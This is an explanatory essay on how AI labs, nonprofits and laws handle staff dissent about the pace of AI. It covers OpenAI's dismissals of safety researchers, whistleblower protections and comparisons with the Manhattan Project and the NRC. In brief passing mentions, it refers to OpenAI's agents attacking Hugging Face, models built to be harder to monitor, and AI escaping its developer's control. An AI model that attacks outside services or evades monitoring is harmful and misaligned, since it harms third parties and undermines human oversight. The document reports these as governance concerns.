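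On 8 October they published their four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with safety researchers outside the company. None of these requests was for a pause. They denied being The Information's source. According to Chan, the letter says Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them."

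OpenAI had already replied to its staff in a memo circulated on 7 October. In it, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Two days later, the company said publicly that "a thorough investigation" had found clear violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

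The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. This is good news for what the three wanted, but it doesn't show why OpenAI fired them. The company may have planned the agreements all along, or the publicity may have made it harder to drop METR.

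### What nobody has proved

The public evidence fits at least three explanations. The researchers may have shared design details with an outsider without permission. They may have done nothing seriously wrong. Or they may have broken a rule that many of their colleagues also break, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because they were inconvenient. In that case, the company's statement and the researchers' complaint would both be partly true.

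The best way to tell whether the firings were pretextual would be to compare how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If 50 employees discussed their work with outsiders on Signal and only the three who campaigned for monitoring lost their jobs, that would strongly suggest a pretext. If the company had also fired a salesperson for doing so, the case for a pretext would be much weaker. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't use them to prove a leak, and the researchers can't use them to disprove one.

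OpenAI had reasons to worry about secrets. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. People who care about safety should also want some secrets kept, because if Astra's design makes models both stronger and harder to monitor, revealing how it works may help other companies build models with the same problem. But an outside evaluator can hardly judge whether a model can be monitored without knowing something about its design. METR's investigators therefore needed some of the information OpenAI wanted to protect, and the people who worked with them had to judge how much to say.

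A few dismissals of safety staff also don't prove that a company targets them. Suppose a company has 300 safety employees and fires 1 percent of all its staff each year for misconduct. It would fire about three of them a year even if it treated everyone alike. Some of those fired would probably have criticized the company, since their job is to notice problems.

KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports another disputed case, from February 2026. OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a coming release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false." Here too, the company gave a reason unrelated to the employee's objection, and outsiders could not check it.

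### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* says they were reportedly fired for leaking and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. Silicon UK noted that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

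Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with some directors after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning over the memo. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

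The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

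Aschenbrenner's account is more detailed than OpenAI's, which makes it easier to believe, but he chose the details. He and Balesni both said they had removed the sensitive parts of documents before sending them to outsiders, but each relied on his own judgment of what was sensitive, which is an obvious weakness in procedure. A company that wants its researchers to consult outsiders could have somebody approve such documents within a day or two. Written approval would make a researcher much harder to fire for sharing a document, though anyone who skipped that step would have a much weaker defense.

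Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, while the three fired in 2026 wanted it to be more open with outside evaluators. If OpenAI punished all four for their views, it punished people on both sides of the debate over how secretive a lab should be.

### How one dismissal can silence other people

When a company fires a critic, her colleagues usually can't read the investigator's file, so they have to guess whether she did something wrong.

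Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her company punishes its critics. If it does, she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will fire a well-known critic in any given year. If it doesn't, she puts the chance at 5 percent, because critics sometimes commit ordinary misconduct. Then the company fires one. The chance that the company punishes critics and fires one is 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3), and the chance that it doesn't punish critics but fires one anyway is 4 percent (0.8 × 0.05). She should now think there is a 60 percent chance that her company punishes critics (0.06 / 0.10). That is triple her original estimate, and her reasoning is correct even if the critic deserved to be fired.

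A vague explanation makes this worse, though companies have decent reasons to give one, such as the privacy of the people they fired and the secrecy of whatever leaked. If OpenAI had told its staff that it fired three people for describing Astra's design to someone without clearance, the others would know what to avoid. "Mishandled sensitive information" could cover almost any conversation with an outsider, so nervous employees with nothing to hide may stop talking to outsiders altogether. Wang wrote that staff were also hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us," which, if true, would leave them even less sure what the three had done.

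In their letter, the three said that current employees were "afraid to speak." This is weak evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone, because the three had already left the company and had an interest in saying so. Complaints that OpenAI discourages staff from speaking openly also predate the dismissals. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over which AI risk research was appropriate to publish. Measuring the effect of the October 2026 dismissals therefore requires knowing how openly people were speaking in September.

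Good evidence would be a comparison of how many concerns staff raised before and after 1 October, in teams that work with outside evaluators and in teams that don't. If the first group went from 20 concerns a month to 8 while the second stayed at 30, the dismissals would be the likely cause, since a general improvement in safety should have reduced both numbers. Other signs of fear would be a switch from signed complaints to anonymous ones, or staff describing in an anonymous survey specific things they had wanted to tell METR but hadn't.

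California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channel with their directors every quarter. The state's attorney general must also publish yearly totals of the reports that AI staff make under the law, starting in 2027. Neither the internal reports nor the public totals will include employees who just stop raising concerns at meetings.

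### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed by name. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous, which is some evidence of fear.

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. It asked the companies to commit to four principles:

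1. **A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay or shares.** OpenAI had dropped the worst of its exit terms twelve days before the letter appeared.
2. **It will provide an anonymous way to report risks to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.** SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and the European Commission opened one for reports to its AI Office in November 2025. Neither rule gives staff an independent expert organization to report to.
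3. **It will let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets.** Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly endorsed much of Jacob Coxon's warning and kept their jobs at Anthropic. The October dismissals make it less clear what OpenAI allows, because the two sides disagree about whether the researchers protected its secrets.
4. **It will not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.** No frontier lab is known to have promised this.

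Companies have understandable reasons to resist the last principle. It would let an employee decide for herself when the other channels had failed, and the company can't take back a secret once she has published it. But without some version of it, a lab whose managers, directors and regulators all ignore a danger can lawfully fire the one person who tells the public.

Soon afterward, senators pointed out in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz that OpenAI requires its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and ban retaliation, and asked whether the company did the same.

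### Who can report what, and to whom

The table compares the protections in SB 53, in a federal bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and in the European Union's AI Act, which borrows its own from an older EU directive on whistleblowers.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Cover reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
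| Who can use it | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Present and former employees, and contractors | Present and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for AI developers | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security gap that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of the AI Act, or a reasonable suspicion that one has happened or is very likely to |
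| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager | The employer, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; the public in limited cases |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

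The law also protects only people in certain jobs. It covers a safety tester, but it probably would not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who tells a manager or a government agency about something she reasonably believes is illegal.

Neither California law protects reports to METR, Redwood Research or a journalist. So even if OpenAI fired Korbak purely for talking to METR, SB 53 would not make that illegal. The three would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warning their managers about Astra and that they had reasonable cause to think it posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They have not publicly said they will sue.

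A lawsuit would at least help reveal what is in the file. Under SB 53, the employee first has to show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is hard to meet with a general statement about trust, so the company would have to explain to a court what she did.

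The federal bill would cover far more people, and it would let employees go to court even if they had signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. As far as is known, Congress has not passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

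### Three employees and three reports

Suppose a tester at a large lab finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. Her manager leaves the result out of the safety report, and the company releases the model. SB 53 covers her because testing for such risks is her job. She can tell the attorney general that the model poses a specific danger and that the company's published account of its risks is misleading, which is a separate violation. She needs reasonable cause to believe each claim, but she doesn't have to be right.

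If the tester sends the same result to a newspaper, SB 53 no longer protects her. In the EU, the directive could still protect her if she had already reported to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if she had reasonable grounds to think the danger was imminent. But those rights come from the national laws of EU countries, so they would be of little use to someone fired in San Francisco.

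Suppose a lab's published safety framework commits it to pausing training if a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability and the safeguards aren't ready. A security engineer learns that both conditions have been met and training is continuing. Before 2026, she could only have said that the company had broken a promise. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the company is probably also breaking the law. She can report it under SB 53 if her job covers such risks, and otherwise under section 1102.5. This is the clearest way for a disagreement about pace to gain legal protection, so staff who want a pause have good reason to get unambiguous conditions for one written into the framework.

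SB 53 also lets the company rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nobody can then report the company for not keeping a promise it has already dropped. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI plans to revise the document that required it to pause in August.

Reporting the breach might not slow the model, either. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. In the earlier illustration, a six-week delay cost a lab $600 million, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine and keep training. The embarrassment would probably hurt it more than the fine. The European Commission can go further and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. But it enforces the AI Act, not companies' promises, so the engineer would have to show that the broken promise also left a serious risk uncontrolled.

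The third employee, who helps train models, has no secret to reveal. The company fires him for telling his manager that it should pause for a year because AI is moving too fast. He hasn't reported a violation, because moving fast is legal. He could argue that the next model poses a catastrophic danger, and if he is as worried about extinction as Hubinger, he certainly believes the danger is substantial. But the danger must also be "specific," and a forecast about the whole industry doesn't identify what this company is doing, with which model, that could cause the disaster. He may not be a covered employee anyway, because his job is training models. The federal bill describes the danger in almost the same words and would probably not help him.

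In 2023, the California Supreme Court ruled that section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation even if the listener already knows about it, so the third employee would not lose protection just because his manager has heard it all before. His difficulty is that he has no violation or specific danger to report. He would be better protected if he were a tester and said that the next training run would probably give the model a particular ability, that its controls had failed a particular test last month, and that the company should wait until they passed. Courts have not yet decided how specific such a warning must be.

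There is a reasonable case for leaving his general opinion unprotected. Someone has to decide when to train a model, and a company could hardly function if it could never fire anyone who disagreed with the schedule. The same protection would have to cover an engineer who keeps telling Anthropic that its six-week delay is a waste of time. The case for protecting the opinion is that it may be the most important thing an employee knows. If many researchers privately believe their company is moving too fast, the public would want to hear it, even though none of them can point to a broken rule.

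A California law may protect part of what he wants to say. Since 1937, it has barred employers from using the threat of dismissal to control their employees' political activity, and the state's courts have read "political" broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause. If he uses his own time to ask Congress for a coordinated pause, and reveals no secrets, the company might not be allowed to fire him for it. No court is known to have applied this rule to a dispute about AI. But because *Pacing the Frontier* was a request to the government, the law could have given the staff who signed it more protection than they would have had for saying the same thing to their managers.

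## How do safety nonprofits handle disagreement about pausing?

Safety nonprofits don't train frontier models, so employees who win an argument about pausing inside one can't directly delay a model. Staff disagree about whether to call for a pause, whether to work with the labs, and whether their own research speeds AI up. The nonprofits have no share price to protect, but many depend on a few funders, on labs that let them examine unreleased models, or on a reputation for fairness that they could lose by campaigning.

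Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can break into well-defended computer systems. Some of its staff think the results justify a six-month pause and want to call for one publicly. Others expect labs to stop sharing models with an organization that campaigns against them, which would leave the public knowing less about the next model. Both groups may want AI to slow down, but under either approach that will happen only if a company or a government acts on what the evaluator says.

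### MIRI turns from research to a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make such AI safe, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

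Two decades later, MIRI's leaders had lost hope that safety research would succeed in time, and they thought a research push they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Then GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected, and they were surprised by how seriously the public took warnings of extinction. So in 2023 MIRI began seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch," the legal and technical means to shut development down later. In 2026, lab employees made a milder version of the off-switch request in *Pacing the Frontier*.

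A footnote to MIRI's update includes an objection to the new priorities from "Lisa," almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research program (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*). She supported some short-term policy work but thought MIRI was stronger at research. She wanted it to give regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at labs better technical evidence of the danger, and to put less effort into philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected more from influencing labs than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

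Almost three years later, there is no international halt, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their own training. That fits her forecast, although the security incidents of summer 2026 explain much of why the labs paused. MIRI's leaders had themselves written that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan they knew of looked worse.

MIRI did not reverse its decision despite Thiergart's objection. It later had a Technical Governance Team, which commented on draft federal guidance about AI risk. This resembles what she had asked for, but there is no evidence that her objection led to it. She was still managing the research program in April 2024, so MIRI had not promptly removed her for disagreeing. It had also published her objection alongside the decision, where donors and job applicants could read it.

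MIRI researchers disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive as well as about strategy. In a fall 2023 poll of most of them, the median estimate was 9 years, but one person estimated 52. Someone who expects human-level AI in 52 years has much less reason to give up research for a campaign to stop it now.

Readers of the announcement raised other objections. One thought that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Another feared that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment seemed to progress over the next few years, even if the progress was illusory. A third, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected the campaign to achieve little politically but to discourage people from doing technical research. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless would not mind that effect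 much, so the objection mainly persuades people who already reject MIRI's reason for the change.

### The researchers who lost their jobs

At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of intelligent agents. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it operate independently while MIRI handled the team's finances. One reader commented on the newsletter that separating would help both sides, because MIRI could campaign more boldly and the researchers might find it easier to get money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

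*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) is a team member's account of how MIRI "eliminated" his team as part of its change of strategy. Abram Demski writes that he spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and then on looking for grants and jobs. So he had a chance to use his voice, but MIRI still closed the team.

Demski disagrees with some former colleagues at MIRI about secrecy, but he did not resign in protest at its call for a halt, and his post does not criticize that call. MIRI had kept some of its work secret, as researchers may do when a result could help someone build dangerous AI. Demski thought that the lack of outside feedback slowed research considerably, and he had trouble seeing how secret work would ever do any good. But publishing may speed up AI capabilities as well as safety research, which is a dilemma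 for anyone who wants safety research to overtake capabilities.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, studies how fast AI is improving. It was set up to support AI strategy and improve forecasts, according to its founding announcement. It worked closely with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended granting Epoch about $4.1 million over two years under its program on the risks of advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*.

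Two months later, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, announced a company called Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI can learn to do people's jobs, and it aims to make it possible to automate the whole economy. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." One of Epoch's directors said sarcastically that this was just what they had wanted for their birthday, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025).

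Oliver Habryka, another critic, took the launch as a sign that Epoch's research had contributed to stronger AI. All Global News' *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers* recalls an earlier controversy that made this suspicion more plausible. In December 2024, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the development of one of its benchmarks, or tests of AI ability. OpenAI then used it to present a new model, and critics thought Epoch should have been more open about the funding. A hard test helps the public judge how capable a model is, but it also gives developers a target. Epoch has acknowledged that some of its work may speed AI up, and considers this acceptable for the sake of better evidence.

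Epoch had not asked for a slowdown in AI, so Besiroglu and Erdil were not rebelling against an employer that wanted a pause. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he had started it to learn more about the risks and had become more skeptical of them as he learned. He personally favored faster development so that people could benefit sooner, and he said that his staff held a range of views. Calling Besiroglu and Erdil traitors assumes that they owed loyalty to a movement for slowing AI down. Many of the critics seem to have assumed that an organization with safety funding must share its funder's worries.

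The founders' choice also followed from their beliefs. *aog's Shortform* lists ideas common among people at Epoch, including that AI would take a long time to transform society, that it would eventually cause explosive economic growth, and that alignment would probably go well. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the founders were wrong about much of this, but that starting the company made sense given what they believed. If so, critics were unlikely to stop them by appealing to loyalty, and would have had to persuade them of the danger instead.

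One critic, Jeroen W, worried in *Jeroen W's Shortform* that Mechanize, like Anthropic, would end up making AI more capable. He asked the founders to explain in writing why their company would do more good than harm, and to take part in a public debate. Seven months after Mechanize's launch, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that their critics had no standard argument to respond to and no text they all accepted. This is a fair description of the debate, but one of the critics could be right even if they disagree with one another.

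The episode raised the question of whether a nonprofit should return donations when its leaders change their minds about AI risk. Suppose a donor worried about extinction gives a nonprofit $3 million for three years of work, and after a year its leaders decide that the fear is exaggerated. The donor is still getting any forecasts it paid for, but if it was also relying on the leaders to withhold research that would speed AI up, it has lost part of what it paid for and might reasonably want the remaining $2 million back. Some readers asked whether Epoch should return money for this reason, but nobody showed that it had broken a promise to its donors.

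Neither Demski nor the founders of Mechanize are examples of people who quit a nonprofit because it was too keen on a pause. There is little public information about why people leave these nonprofits. Someone who leaves quietly may have disagreed about pausing, but may just as easily have found a better salary or moved to another city.

### Two researchers leave labs for independent work

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join the evaluator METR when he publicly backed Jacob Coxon's account of the danger. He had planned to explain his move at some point, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to do it sooner. Josh Engels made a similar move from Google, though Benton has explained his in more detail publicly. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both men were going into independent safety research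 after raising concerns about AI.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety. He thinks engineers could build the technical means to control the pace of AI, but that political will and legal protection for companies that agree to slow down together are missing. He doubts that political will can develop while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing, since a lab could lose control of its AI without the public finding out.

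Benton therefore wants transparency first. Companies would disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. They would face stricter rules for reporting accidents and near misses, and their safety frameworks would have to meet minimum standards, checked by independent assessors. Coxon's post frightened far more people, but Benton's offers specific policies that frightened readers can ask their legislators for.

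Benton gave up whatever say he had in Anthropic's decisions for a job examining labs, so his exit gave him a voice from outside. Some of those labs would never have listened to him while he worked for a competitor. Because METR gets access to some unreleased models, his knowledge may go out of date more slowly than that of someone who leaves the field, as Coxon did. But he'll probably have to keep some of what he learns confidential, and Anthropic has one fewer worried researcher on its staff.

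It is too early to say whether Benton's exit has influenced a decision about pace. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators the day after Benton published his explanation for leaving, but Amodei had presumably written most of his essay by then. Benton may have argued for the idea while he worked there, but outsiders can't check this.

### How much slowing is enough?

Benton thinks that just keeping AI progress at today's pace, when companies are trying to go faster, "could be a win." In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejects such modest goals because it believes only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development will prevent AI from destroying humanity. Benton also thinks humanity may not survive, so Benton and MIRI disagree less about the danger than about what extra time would achieve.

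Suppose superintelligence is three years away if companies accelerate as they hope, and six years away at today's pace. If researchers need five years to learn how to control it, holding today's pace gives them enough time. If they need 40 years, holding today's pace only delays the catastrophe by three years. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are closer to the second view. They think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter, which could take decades.

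A campaigner who holds that view may see an evaluator as making a doomed project look responsible, and the evaluator may think the campaigner is demanding something no government will agree to without better evidence. Their work can still be complementary, because a government enforcing a halt would need people who know how to inspect a lab. The conflict is sharper with people who want to win the race. In 2024, MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued against Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI had fired, that the United States should lead an alliance to stop superintelligence from being built rather than race to build it.

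### Do labs and funders keep nonprofits quiet?

A lab can punish an evaluator by refusing to share its next model. But OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November 2026 even after METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which embarrassed the company. Benton also wrote that AI companies were endangering everyone's lives, even though METR planned to hire him.

These examples suggest that an evaluator can publish bad news about a lab and keep its access, but they don't show what would happen if it campaigned for a pause. If a lab cut off an evaluator soon after it called for a pause, but kept working with a quieter one, that would be good evidence that evaluators have to hold back to keep their access. An evaluator that never mentions pausing may have reasons other than fear of losing access. Its staff may prefer to be neutral experts, as Beth Barnes of METR said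 many researchers do, and a government may trust test results more from an evaluator that isn't campaigning.

Funders who disagree with a nonprofit can withhold money, and it can't operate for long without that. When MIRI changed its strategy, it didn't know how many funders of its alignment research would also fund a campaign. A year later it still didn't know, and it warned in its end-of-year update (2024) that it would have to change its plans drastically if the money didn't come. But it had about $16 million in reserve and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, so it could continue for about two years at that rate without new donations.

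A nonprofit with smaller reserves would be much more vulnerable to losing a funder. Suppose a nonprofit spends $5 million a year and one funder provides $3.5 million of it. If that funder leaves, reserves of $10 million will cover the gap for almost three years, long enough to look for other donors, but reserves of $2.5 million will last less than nine months. A director with only the smaller reserves might avoid a controversial statement even if the funder had never objected to one.

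The grant to Epoch is evidence that Open Philanthropy did not insist on agreement about the pace of AI development. Sevilla had publicly called slowing it a mistake a month before the grant. But this is only one grant, and tolerating a forecaster who opposes slowing down does not show that Open Philanthropy would pay for a campaign to stop AI.

A grantee may also be wrong about what its funder wants. lukeprog, writing as an Open Philanthropy grantmaker in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, said he was encountering more and more misconceptions about which AI work his team funded and why. Grantees who misjudge their funder could keep quiet for no good reason, as employees who misjudge their boss can. Grantees also have to consider Good Ventures, the foundation that has provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy has said it would be more selective about grants that might take up much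 of the foundation's limited attention, and a grant for a controversial campaign could plausibly be one of them. But this doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy has ever refused to fund a group because it advocated a pause.

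## How do other dangerous fields let dissent stop work?

Staff at a lab or nonprofit who lose an argument about pausing can usually do little to make the organization wait while they appeal. Scientists on the Manhattan Project were in the same position. Some older and more regulated fields have since given dissenters more power, and in a few, one worker can halt a job.

### Dissent on the Manhattan Project

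Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that the authorities accused him of spying and did not let him tell his colleagues why he was going. As with OpenAI's secret exit agreements, the people who stayed could learn nothing from his departure, and the work continued. His exit probably achieved more after the war than during it, since he spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

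Other scientists stayed and objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Franck took the committee's report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum, so he left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticizing the report for ignoring the lives that the bomb would probably save. Historians aren't sure that Stimson ever saw the report.

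The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. Its Scientific Panel, made up of four scientists including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, then considered the alternatives. The panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) supported military use, and the committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program. Compton, who had passed on the dissent and criticized it, also helped to judge it.

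The physicist Leo Szilard tried to go over their heads. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he signed with 69 colleagues in Chicago, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them. Edward Teller planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, but later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, the Nuclear Museum reports. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition until the bombs were ready. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima, as the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition* (1945) notes.

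Rotblat objected to building the bomb, and the others objected to using it, much as AI staff may object to training a model or only to releasing it. None of them changed the decision. Delivering their objections more effectively might not have helped Franck or Szilard, because Stimson's advisers had already considered a demonstration and rejected it. But everyone who handled the objections wanted the work to go ahead, nobody had to reply by a given date, and preparations continued in the meantime.

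### Who can object, and whether work waits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power plants, has two formal procedures for dissent, one for drafts and one for decisions it has already made.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who may use it | Who must answer | Does work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Disagreement with foreign policy | The department's direct employees | The secretary of state's policy planning staff, generally within 60 days | No |
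| NRC differing professional opinion | Disagreement with an established position | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, after a panel reports | No, the decision already stands |
| NRC non-concurrence | Disagreement with a draft | Employees who helped write or review it | Usually a senior manager | Usually, unless there is a compelling reason to sign |
| NASA's dissenting opinion process | A decision an employee thinks is against NASA's interests | NASA's direct employees | The lowest manager with authority, with appeals up to the head of NASA | Usually, but managers may accept the risk and proceed |
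| Stop-work authority on US offshore rigs | Imminent danger | Anyone on the rig | The person with final authority over work there | Yes, at once |
| Toyota's cord | A defect or danger on the assembly line | Any worker on the line | The team leader | Yes, if they can't fix the problem in time |
| Clinical trial monitoring board | Interim results that cross a limit set in advance, or another safety concern | The board's members | The trial's sponsor | Not automatically, but sponsors usually stop when the board advises it |

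The last column matters most in a dispute about pace. A guaranteed reply makes someone consider the objection, but the work may be finished before the reply comes. If work stops until someone decides, delay costs the organization money, so its managers have a reason to answer quickly.

### Channels that guarantee a reply

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send an objection past their bosses to the secretary of state's policy staff. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that diplomats generally used it only five to ten times a year. The reply often just restated existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who objected to US political strategy in Iraq, heard long afterwards that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks."

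The channel has sometimes influenced policy. In 2013, the diplomat David Holmes criticized how the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and his message led its leaders to reassess their approach to the region. The Foreign Service Journal (2023), published by the diplomats' professional association, says that recent dissents have led to new policies. But the department keeps most messages secret, so outsiders can't tell how often they influence policy.

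More signers don't seem to give the channel much more power. More than 1,000 employees signed a 2017 message against President Trump's first travel ban. It leaked, and the White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go." In March 2025, ten officers used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026). The journal credits their message with prompting inquiries from Congress, but the administration closed the agency that July. The association that publishes the journal also gave the ten an award, so the journal isn't a neutral source on what they achieved.

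The NRC set up its process for differing professional opinions in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the objection. Where possible, its members come from outside the chain of command of anyone involved, and one comes from a list the dissenter can provide. The panel can interview staff and read internal documents before it reports to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top career official.

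According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 of these opinions since 2004, and the agency had issued decisions on 24. It didn't say how many favored the dissenter. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. People who had left in frustration weren't in the survey, so these figures probably make the process look better than it was.

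In an earlier review, at least 4 percent of staff objections had changed a decision. A panel convened by NRC (2002) read all 47 objections that staff had filed since 1994 under this process and a less formal version of it. It recommended special awards for two filers whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions." The true share is probably higher, because the panel was looking for people who deserved recognition, not counting every change, and six other filers had already been recognized.

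An objection can succeed too late to stop the work. In December 2016, one of the two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The plant's license allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator out of service, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) recounts that agency staff formally objected to the extensions and that the review panel found fault with the assumptions about risk. But most such reviews between 2005 and 2013 had taken 200 to 300 days, so a dissenter could expect the generator to be repaired long before the agency ruled on the objection.

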